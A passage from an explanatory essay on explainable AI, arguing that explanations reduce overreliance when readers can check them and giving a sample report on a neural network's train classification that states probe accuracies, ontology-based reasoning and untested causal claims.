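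Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), incorrect claims about data seemed less accurate to readers when they were linked to the steps of an analysis than when they had no explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A justification for a train meets this condition when the picture is next to it, because anyone can count the wagons. But the picture doesn't show whether the network combined length with freight, so the report has to tell readers.

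### What an honest report should include

Rudin recommends calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Neither term fits the derivation of a single output, but her point applies to the word "because", which suggests a cause. A report on i₁ could read:

> The network classified this train as type B. Mapping networks trained on human labels read from its activations that the train is long and carries freight. On test pictures, these readings were correct 97.0% of the time for length and 94.9% for freight. We wrote an ontology before examining the network, and it defines every long freight train as type B, so the classification agrees with the ontology. The reasoner found no other justification from these readings, but a different ontology could give different reasons. We have not tested whether the network used length or freight, or whether it combined them as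 the ontology does. This justification is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the network's behaviour on other kinds of train, repairing the network or ruling out a hidden reason for its output.

If researchers have tested the network by changing its activations, the results should replace the sentence about missing tests, including the predictions that failed and the kinds of train used.
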